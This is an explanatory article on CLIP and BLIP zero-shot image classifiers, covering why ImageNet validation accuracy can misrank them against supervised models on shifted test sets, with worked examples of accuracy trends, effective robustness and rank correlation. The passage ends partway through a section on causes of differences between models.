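# CLIP and BLIP zero-shot classifiers: why ImageNet validation accuracy can misjudge them, and how they can be ranked without labels

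## What are CLIP and BLIP zero-shot classifiers, and why are they tested on ImageNet?

Zero-shot image classification means sorting images into categories that the model was not specifically trained to recognize. It uses vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images paired with text that can score how well an image matches a sentence. To separate tortoises from sea turtles, a user writes down the two names, and the program scores each photograph against both and returns the better match. The best-known vision-language model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Salesforce Research published another, BLIP, in 2022. A supervised classifier, by contrast, learns from images that people have already labelled and can output only the classes in those labels.

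Researchers usually compare both kinds by their accuracy on the validation set of ImageNet, 50,000 labelled photographs of 1,000 types of object. The reason is clear for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but less clear for CLIP and BLIP, because most people who use them care about other images. Someone choosing among a dozen vision-language models for a folder of unlabelled pictures will often just take the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy, a rule called the ImageNet baseline here. Whether the rule works depends on whether the models rank in the same order on those pictures as on ImageNet validation.

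### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), introduced by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, consists of two networks. An image encoder, either a convolutional ResNet or a vision transformer depending on the version, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. A final linear layer in each network makes the two embeddings the same length, so they can be treated as arrows in the same space. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, measures how well the picture and sentence match. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

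The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The team searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Training ran in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch the program computes the similarity of every image to every text, about 1.07 billion scores, of which only 32,768 belong to real pairs. The loss for image i is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

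where s(i,j) is the cosine similarity of image i and text j, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. The loss is low when the image's own text scores far above all the others in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each text over all the images, and the training code averages the two. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, point out the cost of this design: the loss depends on whatever else happens to be in the batch, so batches have to be large. SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, treats every pair as a separate yes-or-no problem and does better than CLIP with small batches.

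Classification reuses the same machinery. The user puts each class name into a prompt template such as "a photo of a {class}" and runs the resulting sentences through the text encoder. The image goes through the image encoder. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(s(k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j)/τ)

In an invented example, a photograph of a cat on a sofa has similarities of 0.28 to the class name "cat", 0.25 to "fox" and 0.20 to "sofa". Dividing these by τ = 0.01, the smallest value that Radford and colleagues allowed in training, gives scores of 28, 25 and 20, which the softmax converts to 95.2% for "cat", 4.7% for "fox" and 0.03% for "sofa". At τ = 0.07, the value at which training began, the same similarities give 51%, 33% and 16%. Temperature never changes the winning class, so it never changes accuracy. But it can change confidence a great deal,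 which matters for any method that judges a model by its confidence on unlabelled images.

In effect, the text encoder produces the final layer of an ordinary classifier, with the embeddings of the class names replacing the weights a supervised network would learn. These embeddings can be computed once and reused, and changing the names gives a new classifier. Names alone can be ambiguous, though. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a breed of dog. Radford and colleagues found that the plain template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and that averaging the embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5 points. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model.

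With those prompts, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in 2021, up from 11.5% for an earlier attempt at zero-shot classification in 2017. This matched the original ResNet-50, a supervised classifier trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet training images.

### How BLIP differs

Part of BLIP works much like CLIP. In *BLIP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained an image encoder and a text encoder with a contrastive loss, so the similarity of the two embeddings can rank class names as above. BLIP can also score a match in a second way. In its image-text matching mode, the text transformer gains cross-attention layers, which let the computation for each word use individual patches of the image, and a linear layer on top classifies the pair as matched or unmatched. To make this training harder, Li and colleagues favoured mismatched pairs with high contrastive similarity.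 A third mode writes captions.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, lists classification among the uses of BLIP's representations, and a classifier can use either BLIP's contrastive score or its matching score. The contrastive score needs one pass for each image and one for each class name. The matching score needs a pass through the text transformer for every pair of image and class name, or 50 million passes on ImageNet validation. Li and colleagues faced the same problem in image search, so they shortlisted 128 or 256 candidates with the contrastive score and re-ranked only those with the matching score. Because the two scores can disagree, an ImageNet accuracy for "BLIP" is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

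BLIP was also trained on far fewer images, with 14 million in the basic version and 129 million in the larger one, against CLIP's 400 million pairs. Li and colleagues tried to make up for this by cleaning the text, because web captions often don't describe what the picture shows. They fine-tuned two copies of a first version of the model on COCO, a dataset with human-written captions. One copy, the captioner, wrote a new caption for each web image. The other, the filter, removed any caption, old or new, that it classed as unmatched. For one image, the filter dropped the web text "living in my little white house" and kept the synthetic caption "a tiny white flower with a bee in it". They then trained a new model on the remaining image-caption pairs.

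With 14 million training images, cleaning the data raised the model's score from 78.4% to 80.6%, measured as the share of COCO test images for which it ranked a correct caption first. The cleaned dataset also held more texts, which made training longer, so Li and colleagues trained a control model on the original web texts, repeated until training was equally long. The control scored 78.3%, so the gain came from the captions and not from extra training.

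Two details complicate comparisons between BLIP and CLIP. First, Li and colleagues report no zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, so every such figure for BLIP comes from later work by others. They do report zero-shot image search, where the BLIP model trained on 14 million images found the right caption for 94.8% of test photographs and CLIP for 88.0%, but they had first fine-tuned BLIP on COCO captions. Second, Radford and colleagues trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch, while BLIP's image encoder started from a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. Calling BLIP "zero-shot" on ImageNet is therefore a little generous, because images from the same collection shaped its starting point, even though no one trained the finished model to output the 1,000 classes.

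### ImageNet and its offshoots

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs organised by WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words into concepts. The name usually refers to the subset used for an annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Since 2012 this subset has had a fixed list of 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels are kept secret. The organisers collected candidate pictures by searching for the class names on image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm the contents. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. Because the test labels are secret, most papers report accuracy on the validation set instead.

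Several groups have since built further test sets on the same classes, most of them to find out how far accuracy falls when the pictures change:

- ImageNet-V2 is a remake, for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process and obtained 10,000 new photographs.
- ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, holds 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
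- ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), consists of 7,500 real images that survived selection because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.
- ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, contains photographs of objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

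Three of these cover only part of ImageNet's class list, which affects the comparison because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. The usual remedy is to restrict predictions to the classes covered and compare the result with accuracy on the same classes of ImageNet validation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does this for ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same method in 2020 and found that a supervised ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the ordinary photographs and 63.9% of the ImageNet-R renditions. Restricting a zero-shot classifier only requires leaving out the other 800 class names.

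ImageNet-A needs more caution than the other test sets because it was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a model's score partly reflects how much the model resembles that ResNet-50. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that supervised models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy climbs steeply among models above that level.

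Researchers disagree about how far these sets lie from ImageNet. Taori and colleagues classify ImageNet-V2 as a natural distribution shift, whereas *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists it as in-distribution, alongside the validation set.

### What a validation accuracy estimates

Nobody can measure a classifier's accuracy on every image it might be given. The standard approach, as Recht and colleagues describe it, is to assume a source of labelled images, draw a sample from it, and use accuracy on the sample to estimate accuracy on the whole source. With 10,000 images, chance alone moves the estimate by at most about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence; with ImageNet's 50,000, the margin is under half a point. The estimate is reliable only if the sample comes from the source one cares about and the model's developers have not tuned the model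 to that sample.

The 2019 remake of ImageNet tested whether models' accuracy and ranking on the validation set would hold on new images. Every supervised model lost accuracy, typically 11 to 14 points, far more than chance would explain. The newest and most tuned models lost slightly less than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had over-tuned to the old validation set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which was reassuring for anyone choosing between them.

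That reassurance applies to models trained on ImageNet. For them the validation set is an in-distribution test set, because it comes from much the same source as the training images and has a known relation to what the training optimised. CLIP has no such set, because its training data was scraped from the web without class labels, so no held-out part of it can yield a classification accuracy. By convention, researchers use ImageNet validation instead. It still measures quite precisely how well the model names the objects in ImageNet photographs, but the reason for treating that accuracy as the central one, and every other dataset as a departure from it, no longer applies.

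ImageNet is not an independent test of CLIP either. Radford and colleagues added every missing WordNet concept to the search queries they used to collect training data, and the ImageNet classes are WordNet concepts. They compared candidate training objectives by how efficiently each raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They also acknowledge that they repeatedly checked results on full validation sets while developing the model. Overlap between training and test images seems to have mattered less. Across 35 test datasets, a median of 2.2% of images had a near-duplicate in the training data, and the effect on accuracy rarely exceeded 0.1 percentage points.

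A dataset can differ from CLIP's training data far more than ImageNet does. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with almost no similar images in the training data, CLIP got 88% accuracy, less than a simple logistic regression on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues say CLIP's approach relies on the hope that enough varied training data will make everything "effectively in-distribution", an assumption they call naive.

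### Measuring whether an order holds

Comparing many models on two test sets requires a scale on which a given difference means roughly the same thing at any accuracy. Going from 50% to 51% accuracy removes 2% of the errors, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. The logit scale replaces an accuracy a with log(a/(1−a)), which puts 50% at 0, 76.2% at 1.16, 90% at 2.20 and 99% at 4.60. On this scale, 50% and 51% are 0.04 apart, while 98% and 99% are 0.70 apart. The probit scale, which uses the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, behaves very similarly.

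When the models in a group are plotted by their accuracy on two test sets, the points often fall close to a straight line, called the group's accuracy trend. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, fitted such a line to 219 models on the probit scale and got an R² of 0.996, where 1 would mean that every model lies exactly on the line. Recht and colleagues had earlier fitted a line in plain percentages, in which accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is 1.11 times accuracy on ImageNet, minus 20.2. DenseNet-161, a supervised network, scores 77.1% on ImageNet, so this line predicts 65.4% on ImageNet-V2, close to the measured 65.3%. The line fits less well at low accuracies. For a method that predates deep networks and scores 35.1% on ImageNet, it predicts 18.8%, but the measured figure was 24.1%. Below about 18%, it predicts negative accuracies. Miller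 and colleagues found that trends were substantially more precise on the probit or logit scale than in plain percentages.

Effective robustness is a model's height above the trend. Taori and colleagues define it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β the accuracy that the trend predicts from acc₁. They illustrate the need for it with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted one; model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose the trend is the ImageNet-V2 line in plain percentages. It predicts 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B, so A has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and B of −3.7.

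Model B is still the better choice for the shifted images, by one point. Someone picking a model wants the highest acc₂, so effective robustness matters to them only because it can change the order. The trend predicts that B leads by 11.1 points, and A's advantage in effective robustness is 10.1 points. In general, with a rising trend, the model that is less accurate on the standard set overtakes the other when its advantage in effective robustness exceeds the gap that the trend predicts. ImageNet accuracy ranks the candidates correctly if they all lie on one rising line, but it can misrank them if they scatter around the line or if some follow a different one, as CLIP models do when plotted with supervised classifiers.

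Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is based on how many places, d, each model moves between the two rankings. With n models and no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)).

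Recht and colleagues report results for eight supervised models from their full list of 65. Only the top two, PNASNet and NASNet, change places between the old images and the new ones. One of the 28 pairs changes order, so tau is (27 − 1)/28 = 0.93. Two models move by one place each, so rho is 1 − 12/504 = 0.98. If the worst of the eight had instead moved to the top and pushed the rest down by one, seven pairs would have changed order and tau would be 0.50. Rho would be only 0.33, because it squares each model's change in rank and so gives more weight to one large move.

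Both numbers depend heavily on which models are included. The eight above range from 35% to 83% on the old images, and almost any test would rank the weakest of them last. For the best two alone, tau is −1, but that reversal may be chance, since both scored 72.2% on the new images when rounded to one decimal place, with a margin of about a point either way. A high rank correlation across models of widely varying accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the choice most people face, between a few good models with similar ImageNet scores.

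## Do CLIP and BLIP follow the same accuracy trend as supervised classifiers?

CLIP does not follow the same accuracy trend as supervised classifiers on most shifted test sets. The two groups fall on separate lines when plotted together, and a CLIP-type model scores well above a supervised one with the same ImageNet accuracy. The exception is ImageNet-V2, where the lines lie close together. Few studies have tested BLIP by itself, so its position is much less certain.

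### The case for a single line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues made the broadest case that classifiers follow a single line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. Besides the ImageNet comparison already described, they trained many kinds of classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a remake of its test set. Across 1,060 models, the line had an R² of 0.997. Longer training, more training images or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. They point out that when models follow such a line, in-distribution accuracy is enough to choose between them, as the ImageNet baseline assumes.

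The claim covered only models trained on the in-distribution data, and it sometimes failed even for them. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital.

They also tested models that had never trained on CIFAR-10. They restricted supervised ImageNet classifiers to the classes that match CIFAR-10's ten. These models formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets. Two CLIP models landed slightly above the main line but below the ImageNet classifiers.

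This was slim evidence about CLIP because it covered only two models and ten classes, and the departure from the trend was small. The ImageNet classifiers, which had learned nothing from text, departed further. Like CLIP, they had not trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues had expected such a departure, since training on one set of images should favour patterns that work better on that set's own test images than on a remake of them. If the same holds for ImageNet, supervised classifiers have an advantage on the validation set that CLIP lacks, and that alone would put CLIP above their line.

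### Why models fall on a line at all

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute the linear trend to the similarity of the models' predictions. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each one gets right every image that the weaker ones get right. Then all three models classify 60% of the images correctly, only the better two classify another 10% correctly, and only the best classifies a further 10% correctly. On a new test set, each model's accuracy is still roughly the sum of the groups it classifies correctly. If the shift changes the size of every group by a similar proportion, equal steps in the old accuracy become roughly equal steps in the new one, and the points lie near a line. A shift that changes the groups by very different proportions could break this trend. If the first group shrank to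 50%, the second grew to 40% and the third vanished, the new accuracies would be 50%, 90% and 90%.

Real models do not nest perfectly, so Mania and Sra measured how often a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and fewer than 5% for 76% of pairs. They also found that a slice holding a share p of the ImageNet images held between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008 of the ImageNet-V2 images.

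With a shift of that size, the 70% model in the nested example can lie at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. If the three models make their mistakes independently, a shift of the same size could change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model would then be 16.3 points off the line and less accurate than the model that was weakest before the shift. Similar mistakes therefore help preserve the ranking as well as the linear trend.

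CLIP came out while Mania and Sra were revising their paper, and they noted that it was the only model with improved robustness on ImageNet-V2. They guessed that "CLIP is not similar to previous models" but left the analysis to others. Another possible explanation they gave was that a model trained on different data might do unusually well on the kinds of images that become more common after the shift.

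Miller and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. Two classes of images are two round clouds of points in a space of d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. For linear classifiers trained without knowledge of that direction, they prove that, with high probability,

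Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to the probit scale and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in their simulation, an accuracy of 90% becomes about 82% and one of 80% becomes about 72%. The proof needs the classifier to be independent of the shift. Pretraining on other data can break this condition, because those data may contain information about the direction of the shift, and the model can then lie above the line. CLIP's 400 million web images presumably include plenty of sketches and cartoons, so it is an obvious candidate.

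Neither theory predicts how far above the line CLIP should be. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues later looked for a measurable cause in *Models Out Of Line* (2022), comparing 66 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2 and on artificially corrupted photographs. No single property, including ImageNet accuracy, consistently explained accuracy on the shifted images. However, half of their models were blends of a zero-shot CLIP model with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the result is weaker evidence about zero-shot CLIP.

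### Supervised and zero-shot models together

Two studies from 2024 compared large numbers of supervised and zero-shot classifiers. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, collected 173 models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and 89 zero-shot classifiers, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP, BLIP, its successor BLIP-2, and FLAVA, another model trained on images and text. To show the need for their own label-free measure, SoftmaxCorr, they used ImageNet accuracy as one of the baselines. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was 0.954, but it was between 0.452 and 0.619 on the other four natural test sets and 0.637 on ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial blur.

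Tu and colleagues also computed a weighted Kendall's tau, which gives more weight to disagreements near the top of the ranking. It also fell, from 0.911 on ImageNet-V2 to 0.431 on ImageNet-R and 0.467 on ImageNet-Sketch, so ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to the best models on those last two datasets.

Their plots show the vision-language models following different lines from the supervised ones, but their correlations are for the whole pool. A pooled correlation can't show whether each group follows its own line closely or the models are just widely scattered. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) tested 36 supervised classifiers and 39 vision-language models on the same five natural test sets, and calculated R² for all 75 models and for each group separately. R² here is the share of the variation in accuracy on a shifted test set that a straight line from ImageNet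 accuracy explains.

| Shifted test set | Tu and colleagues: Spearman's rho, all models | Shi and colleagues: R², all 75 models | R², 36 supervised | R², 39 vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.505 | 0.075 | 0.824 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.452 | 0.020 | 0.801 | 0.851 |
| ObjectNet | 0.619 | 0.273 | 0.900 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.523 | 0.578 |

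Within the supervised classifiers, and within the vision-language models, ImageNet accuracy explains at least 80% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. When the two groups are pooled, it explains 27% on ObjectNet and almost nothing on the other two. Rank correlations also drop when the groups are pooled. On ImageNet-R, Spearman's rho is 0.887 among the supervised classifiers and 0.943 among the vision-language models, but 0.042 for the whole pool. Shi and colleagues report all correlations without their signs, so the pooled rho of 0.339 on ObjectNet could be a weak positive or a weak negative correlation.

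On ImageNet-A, a straight line fits poorly even within one group, but the rank correlations within groups are still high, at 0.877 and 0.915. The points probably follow a curve, as Taori and colleagues found for supervised models on this set, which would weaken the linear fit without changing the order of the models.

The two studies find the same pattern but differ on its size. On ImageNet-R, Tu and colleagues report a pooled rho of 0.452, while Shi and colleagues report 0.042. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. Shi and colleagues' supervised classifiers are mostly standard networks, some as old as AlexNet. Tu and colleagues included networks first trained on much larger collections, such as Instagram photographs, which may make the groups less distinct.

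### How two good lines make one bad correlation

Four of the models that Shi and colleagues tested give a small example of the effect. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are supervised classifiers. CLIP-RN50 and the larger CLIP-RN50x4 are CLIP models whose image encoders are also ResNets.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.3% | 61.0% | 31.6% |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 57.3% | 27.2% |
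| CLIP-RN50x4 | 64.1% | 57.3% | 50.4% |
| CLIP-RN50 | 57.9% | 51.1% | 39.8% |

On the logit scale, ResNet18's accuracy is 0.838 on ImageNet and −0.985 on ObjectNet, and ResNet50's is 1.010 and −0.772. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.212/0.172, or 1.23. CLIP-RN50's ImageNet accuracy is 0.319 on the same scale, 0.519 below ResNet18's, so the line predicts −0.985 − 1.23 × 0.519 = −1.62 on ObjectNet, or about 16.5%. CLIP-RN50 actually scored 39.8%, so its effective robustness is about 23 points.

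This line can only illustrate the method, because a line fits any two points perfectly. It also extends 12 percentage points below the weaker ResNet, although the two ResNets are only 3.5 percentage points apart. But the conclusion that CLIP-RN50 is above the supervised trend does not depend on the slope. Even a flat line would predict 27.2%, the score of ResNet18, and a rising line would predict less.

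Within each model family, the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy also does better on ObjectNet. The order reverses in all four comparisons between a ResNet and a CLIP model. ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy therefore agree on the order of two of the six pairs and disagree on four, so Kendall's tau between them is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

The same thing happens to an ordinary correlation. Its sign comes from the covariance, which is positive when models with high accuracy on one test set also tend to have high accuracy on the other. For two groups of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts:

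cov(x, y) = W + ¼ (x̄₁ − x̄₂)(ȳ₁ − ȳ₂)

The pooled R² between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on a shifted test set can be near zero even when two groups of models each follow a good trend. The pooled covariance is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance between the group averages, and these two parts can have opposite signs. For ObjectNet, the within-group part is +10.1 squared percentage points. The ResNets average 10.55 points more than the CLIP models on ImageNet but 15.7 points less on ObjectNet, which makes the between-group part −41.4. The total is −31.3, and the correlation is −0.61. Shi and colleagues' 75 models span a wider range of accuracies within each group, which makes the within-group part larger, and on ImageNet-R the two parts must nearly cancel.

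ImageNet accuracy is still useful for choosing among supervised classifiers, at least for shifts like these, but it is unreliable for comparing them with zero-shot classifiers. Someone choosing among these four models by ImageNet accuracy would pick ResNet50, which is almost 19 points less accurate than CLIP-RN50x4 on ObjectNet.

### The ImageNet-V2 exception

On ImageNet-V2, as on ImageNet, the CLIP models are less accurate than the ResNets on average. Both parts of the covariance are therefore positive, and the correlation across the four models is 0.94. The correlation can be this high even if CLIP does not follow the supervised line. The line through the two ResNets predicts 45.8% for CLIP-RN50 on ImageNet-V2, and it scored 51.1%, so CLIP is above the line here too. But an advantage of about five points is too small to put CLIP-RN50 ahead of ResNet18, which leads it by almost 12 points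 on ImageNet. CLIP-RN50x4 trails ResNet18 by 5.7 points on ImageNet and ties with it on ImageNet-V2.

The larger sample of 75 models has the same small gap. When Shi and colleagues used one line for all the models to predict ImageNet-V2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, the mean absolute error was 0.040. With a separate line for each group, it was 0.013 for supervised classifiers and 0.014 for vision-language models. The single line's error was about three times as large, despite its high R² of 0.962.

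Shi and colleagues attribute the exception to ImageNet-V2 being a remake of ImageNet. Its photographs look much like the old ones, so even misleading cues that a supervised classifier learned from ImageNet, such as a typical background, still work. Drawings and unusual viewpoints remove more of those cues. This is a hypothesis that they did not test by removing the cues directly, but it fits the order of the results. Checking the ImageNet baseline only on ImageNet-V2 would therefore make it look far more reliable than it is for images that differ more.

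### Newer models, and BLIP

Both of these model collections stop at about 2023, but more recent evidence points the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers and ranks them by accuracy on shifted images, without adjusting for their ordinary accuracy. Vision-language models take 14 of the top 15 places. The best reaches 0.87, against 0.79 for the best model trained by self-supervision (without labels or text) on a large image collection. This ranking doesn't show whether ImageNet accuracy would have put the models in the wrong order, because the vision-language models might also lead on ImageNet.

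*Beyond Accuracy* attributes part of the lead to the language side of these models, since the self-supervised models also had large training sets. That is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways, including the images they were trained on. The 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment is another reason for caution, because the classifiers furthest from the line were trained without any text.

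*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests vision-language models on naturally difficult images in classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object) and answering questions about pictures. It focuses on the robustness of these models, so it adds little on whether they follow the same accuracy trend as supervised classifiers.

The trend among vision-language models is based almost entirely on CLIP models. Shi and colleagues' 39 vision-language models include one BLIP model and one ALBEF, an earlier model from the same company as BLIP. The other 37 are OpenAI's CLIP models or come from OpenCLIP, an open-source library of CLIP-type models. Some of those 37 are near-duplicates, because the same OpenAI weights appear more than once and several other entries are consecutive checkpoints from a single training run. The trend therefore probably looks tidier than it would with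 39 independent models.

Tu and colleagues include BLIP and BLIP-2 but do not say how many versions they used. Of their 89 models, 66 are from OpenCLIP, so at most 23 are BLIP, BLIP-2 or FLAVA. They report no separate correlation for any of these three. They argue that ImageNet validation may be a poor proxy for models like CLIP and BLIP, but they base this on the size and variety of the training data, and BLIP was trained on far fewer images than CLIP.

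BLIP might also behave differently because its training started from ImageNet-trained weights. These may have left it some of the advantage that supervised classifiers have on ImageNet photographs, which would place it between the two lines. Its later training on web images and captions could equally have erased that advantage and left it near CLIP. One BLIP model among 75 is too few to tell. A proper test would need several BLIP versions, all classifying with the same one of BLIP's two scores, on ImageNet and on each of the shifted sets.

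## Do vision-language models follow the same trend as one another?

Vision-language models do not all share one accuracy trend. CLIP models trained on images from the same source tend to fall near the same line, and the line differs between sources. These lines are probably closer to each other than to the supervised line, since a single line fitted Shi and colleagues' 39 vision-language models fairly well. But the gaps are large enough to change how models with similar ImageNet accuracy rank. Researchers who trained their own CLIP models traced most of the gaps to the training images. For models whose training data are private, including OpenAI's, that explanation is an inference.

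### OpenAI's images and LAION's

Most publicly available CLIP models were trained on one of two collections. One is OpenAI's set of 400 million image-text pairs, which it has never released. The other is LAION, a family of public datasets drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. LAION-400M has about 400 million English pairs and LAION-2B about 2.3 billion. LAION's organisers used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to filter the pairs, keeping only those whose image and text it scored as similar enough.

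In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, a separate study from the one on SoftmaxCorr, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) found that models trained on LAION follow a different trend from models trained on OpenAI's data. They tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet-X, which labels the ImageNet validation images for 16 factors such as pose, background and lighting. For each of the ten factors with enough images, they compared accuracy on the images with that label against accuracy on all of ImageNet-X, using the probit scale. At the same overall accuracy, models trained on LAION did better on the images labelled for shape, while models trained on OpenAI's data did better on those labelled for background and pose. Models trained on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs all followed the same trend.

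Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) extended the study to 84 zero-shot models in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* and reported the same pattern. All these images come from ImageNet validation, so a single validation accuracy averages over kinds of image on which the two groups of models have different strengths.

The two groups also improve at different rates. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models of several sizes on LAION and compared them with OpenAI's. For each group they fitted the curve

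E = βC^α

where E is the error rate, C is the total computation used in training, and β and α are constants. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^α, so a more negative α means faster improvement.

| Test | α, OpenAI's data | α, LAION | Error removed by ten times the computation, OpenAI's data | Same, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.16 | −0.11 | 31% | 22% |
| Shifted ImageNet sets | −0.24 | −0.13 | 42% | 26% |
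| Image search on COCO | −0.05 | −0.08 | 11% | 17% |
| Image search on Flickr30K | −0.10 | −0.19 | 21% | 35% |

Extra computation improves classification more for models trained on OpenAI's data, and image search more for models trained on LAION. The OpenAI figures are rough because they come from three vision transformers, although adding OpenAI's ResNet models gave the same pattern.

Someone choosing between two models with the same design may find that they score almost the same on ImageNet but differ widely on another task. ViT-L/14 is a large vision transformer that cuts each image into squares 14 pixels wide. OpenAI's version scores 75.5% on ImageNet and the version trained on LAION-2B scores 75.2%. This 0.3-point gap is smaller than the 0.4-point gap Cherti and colleagues got by training a smaller model twice with identical settings (63.3% and 63.7%). But on COCO image search, the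 LAION model puts the right picture among its top five results for 71.1% of captions, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's.

This pair is not perfectly matched, because the LAION model was trained on 34 billion examples, counting repeats, and OpenAI's on 13 billion. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M for 13 billion examples is a fairer comparison. It is almost three points less accurate than OpenAI's on ImageNet (72.8% against 75.5%), but almost 12 points more accurate at telling apart 196 types of car (89.5% against 77.8%). The same reversal occurs at both smaller model sizes.

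Some of these gaps don't come from the source, though. On MNIST's handwritten digits, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the one trained on LAION-400M both score about 76%, while the one trained on LAION-2B scores 54%.

Cherti and colleagues attribute the different rates of improvement to the training data. They copied OpenAI's designs and most of its training recipe. Apart from the data, the main difference was batch size, and varying it in control runs changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. They suggest that OpenAI's way of collecting images made its data more similar to ImageNet, whereas LAION's filter favoured images with closely matching captions, which would suit image search. They did not test this, but they propose varying how a dataset is put together, for example by filtering web pages with a stronger CLIP model, and seeing how the rates of improvement change on each task.

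### Testing one cause at a time

Comparing finished models that differ in several ways cannot isolate a cause. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, instead ran controlled experiments to find out why CLIP lies above the supervised trend. Their answer also bears on why CLIP models differ from one another. They considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the source of those images, the use of text in training, the use of prompts in classification, and the contrastive loss.

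They relied on earlier work for the effect of the number of images, including Miller and colleagues' finding that more training images move a model along its line but not off it. Models trained on the LAION subsets share a trend, which is consistent with this finding.

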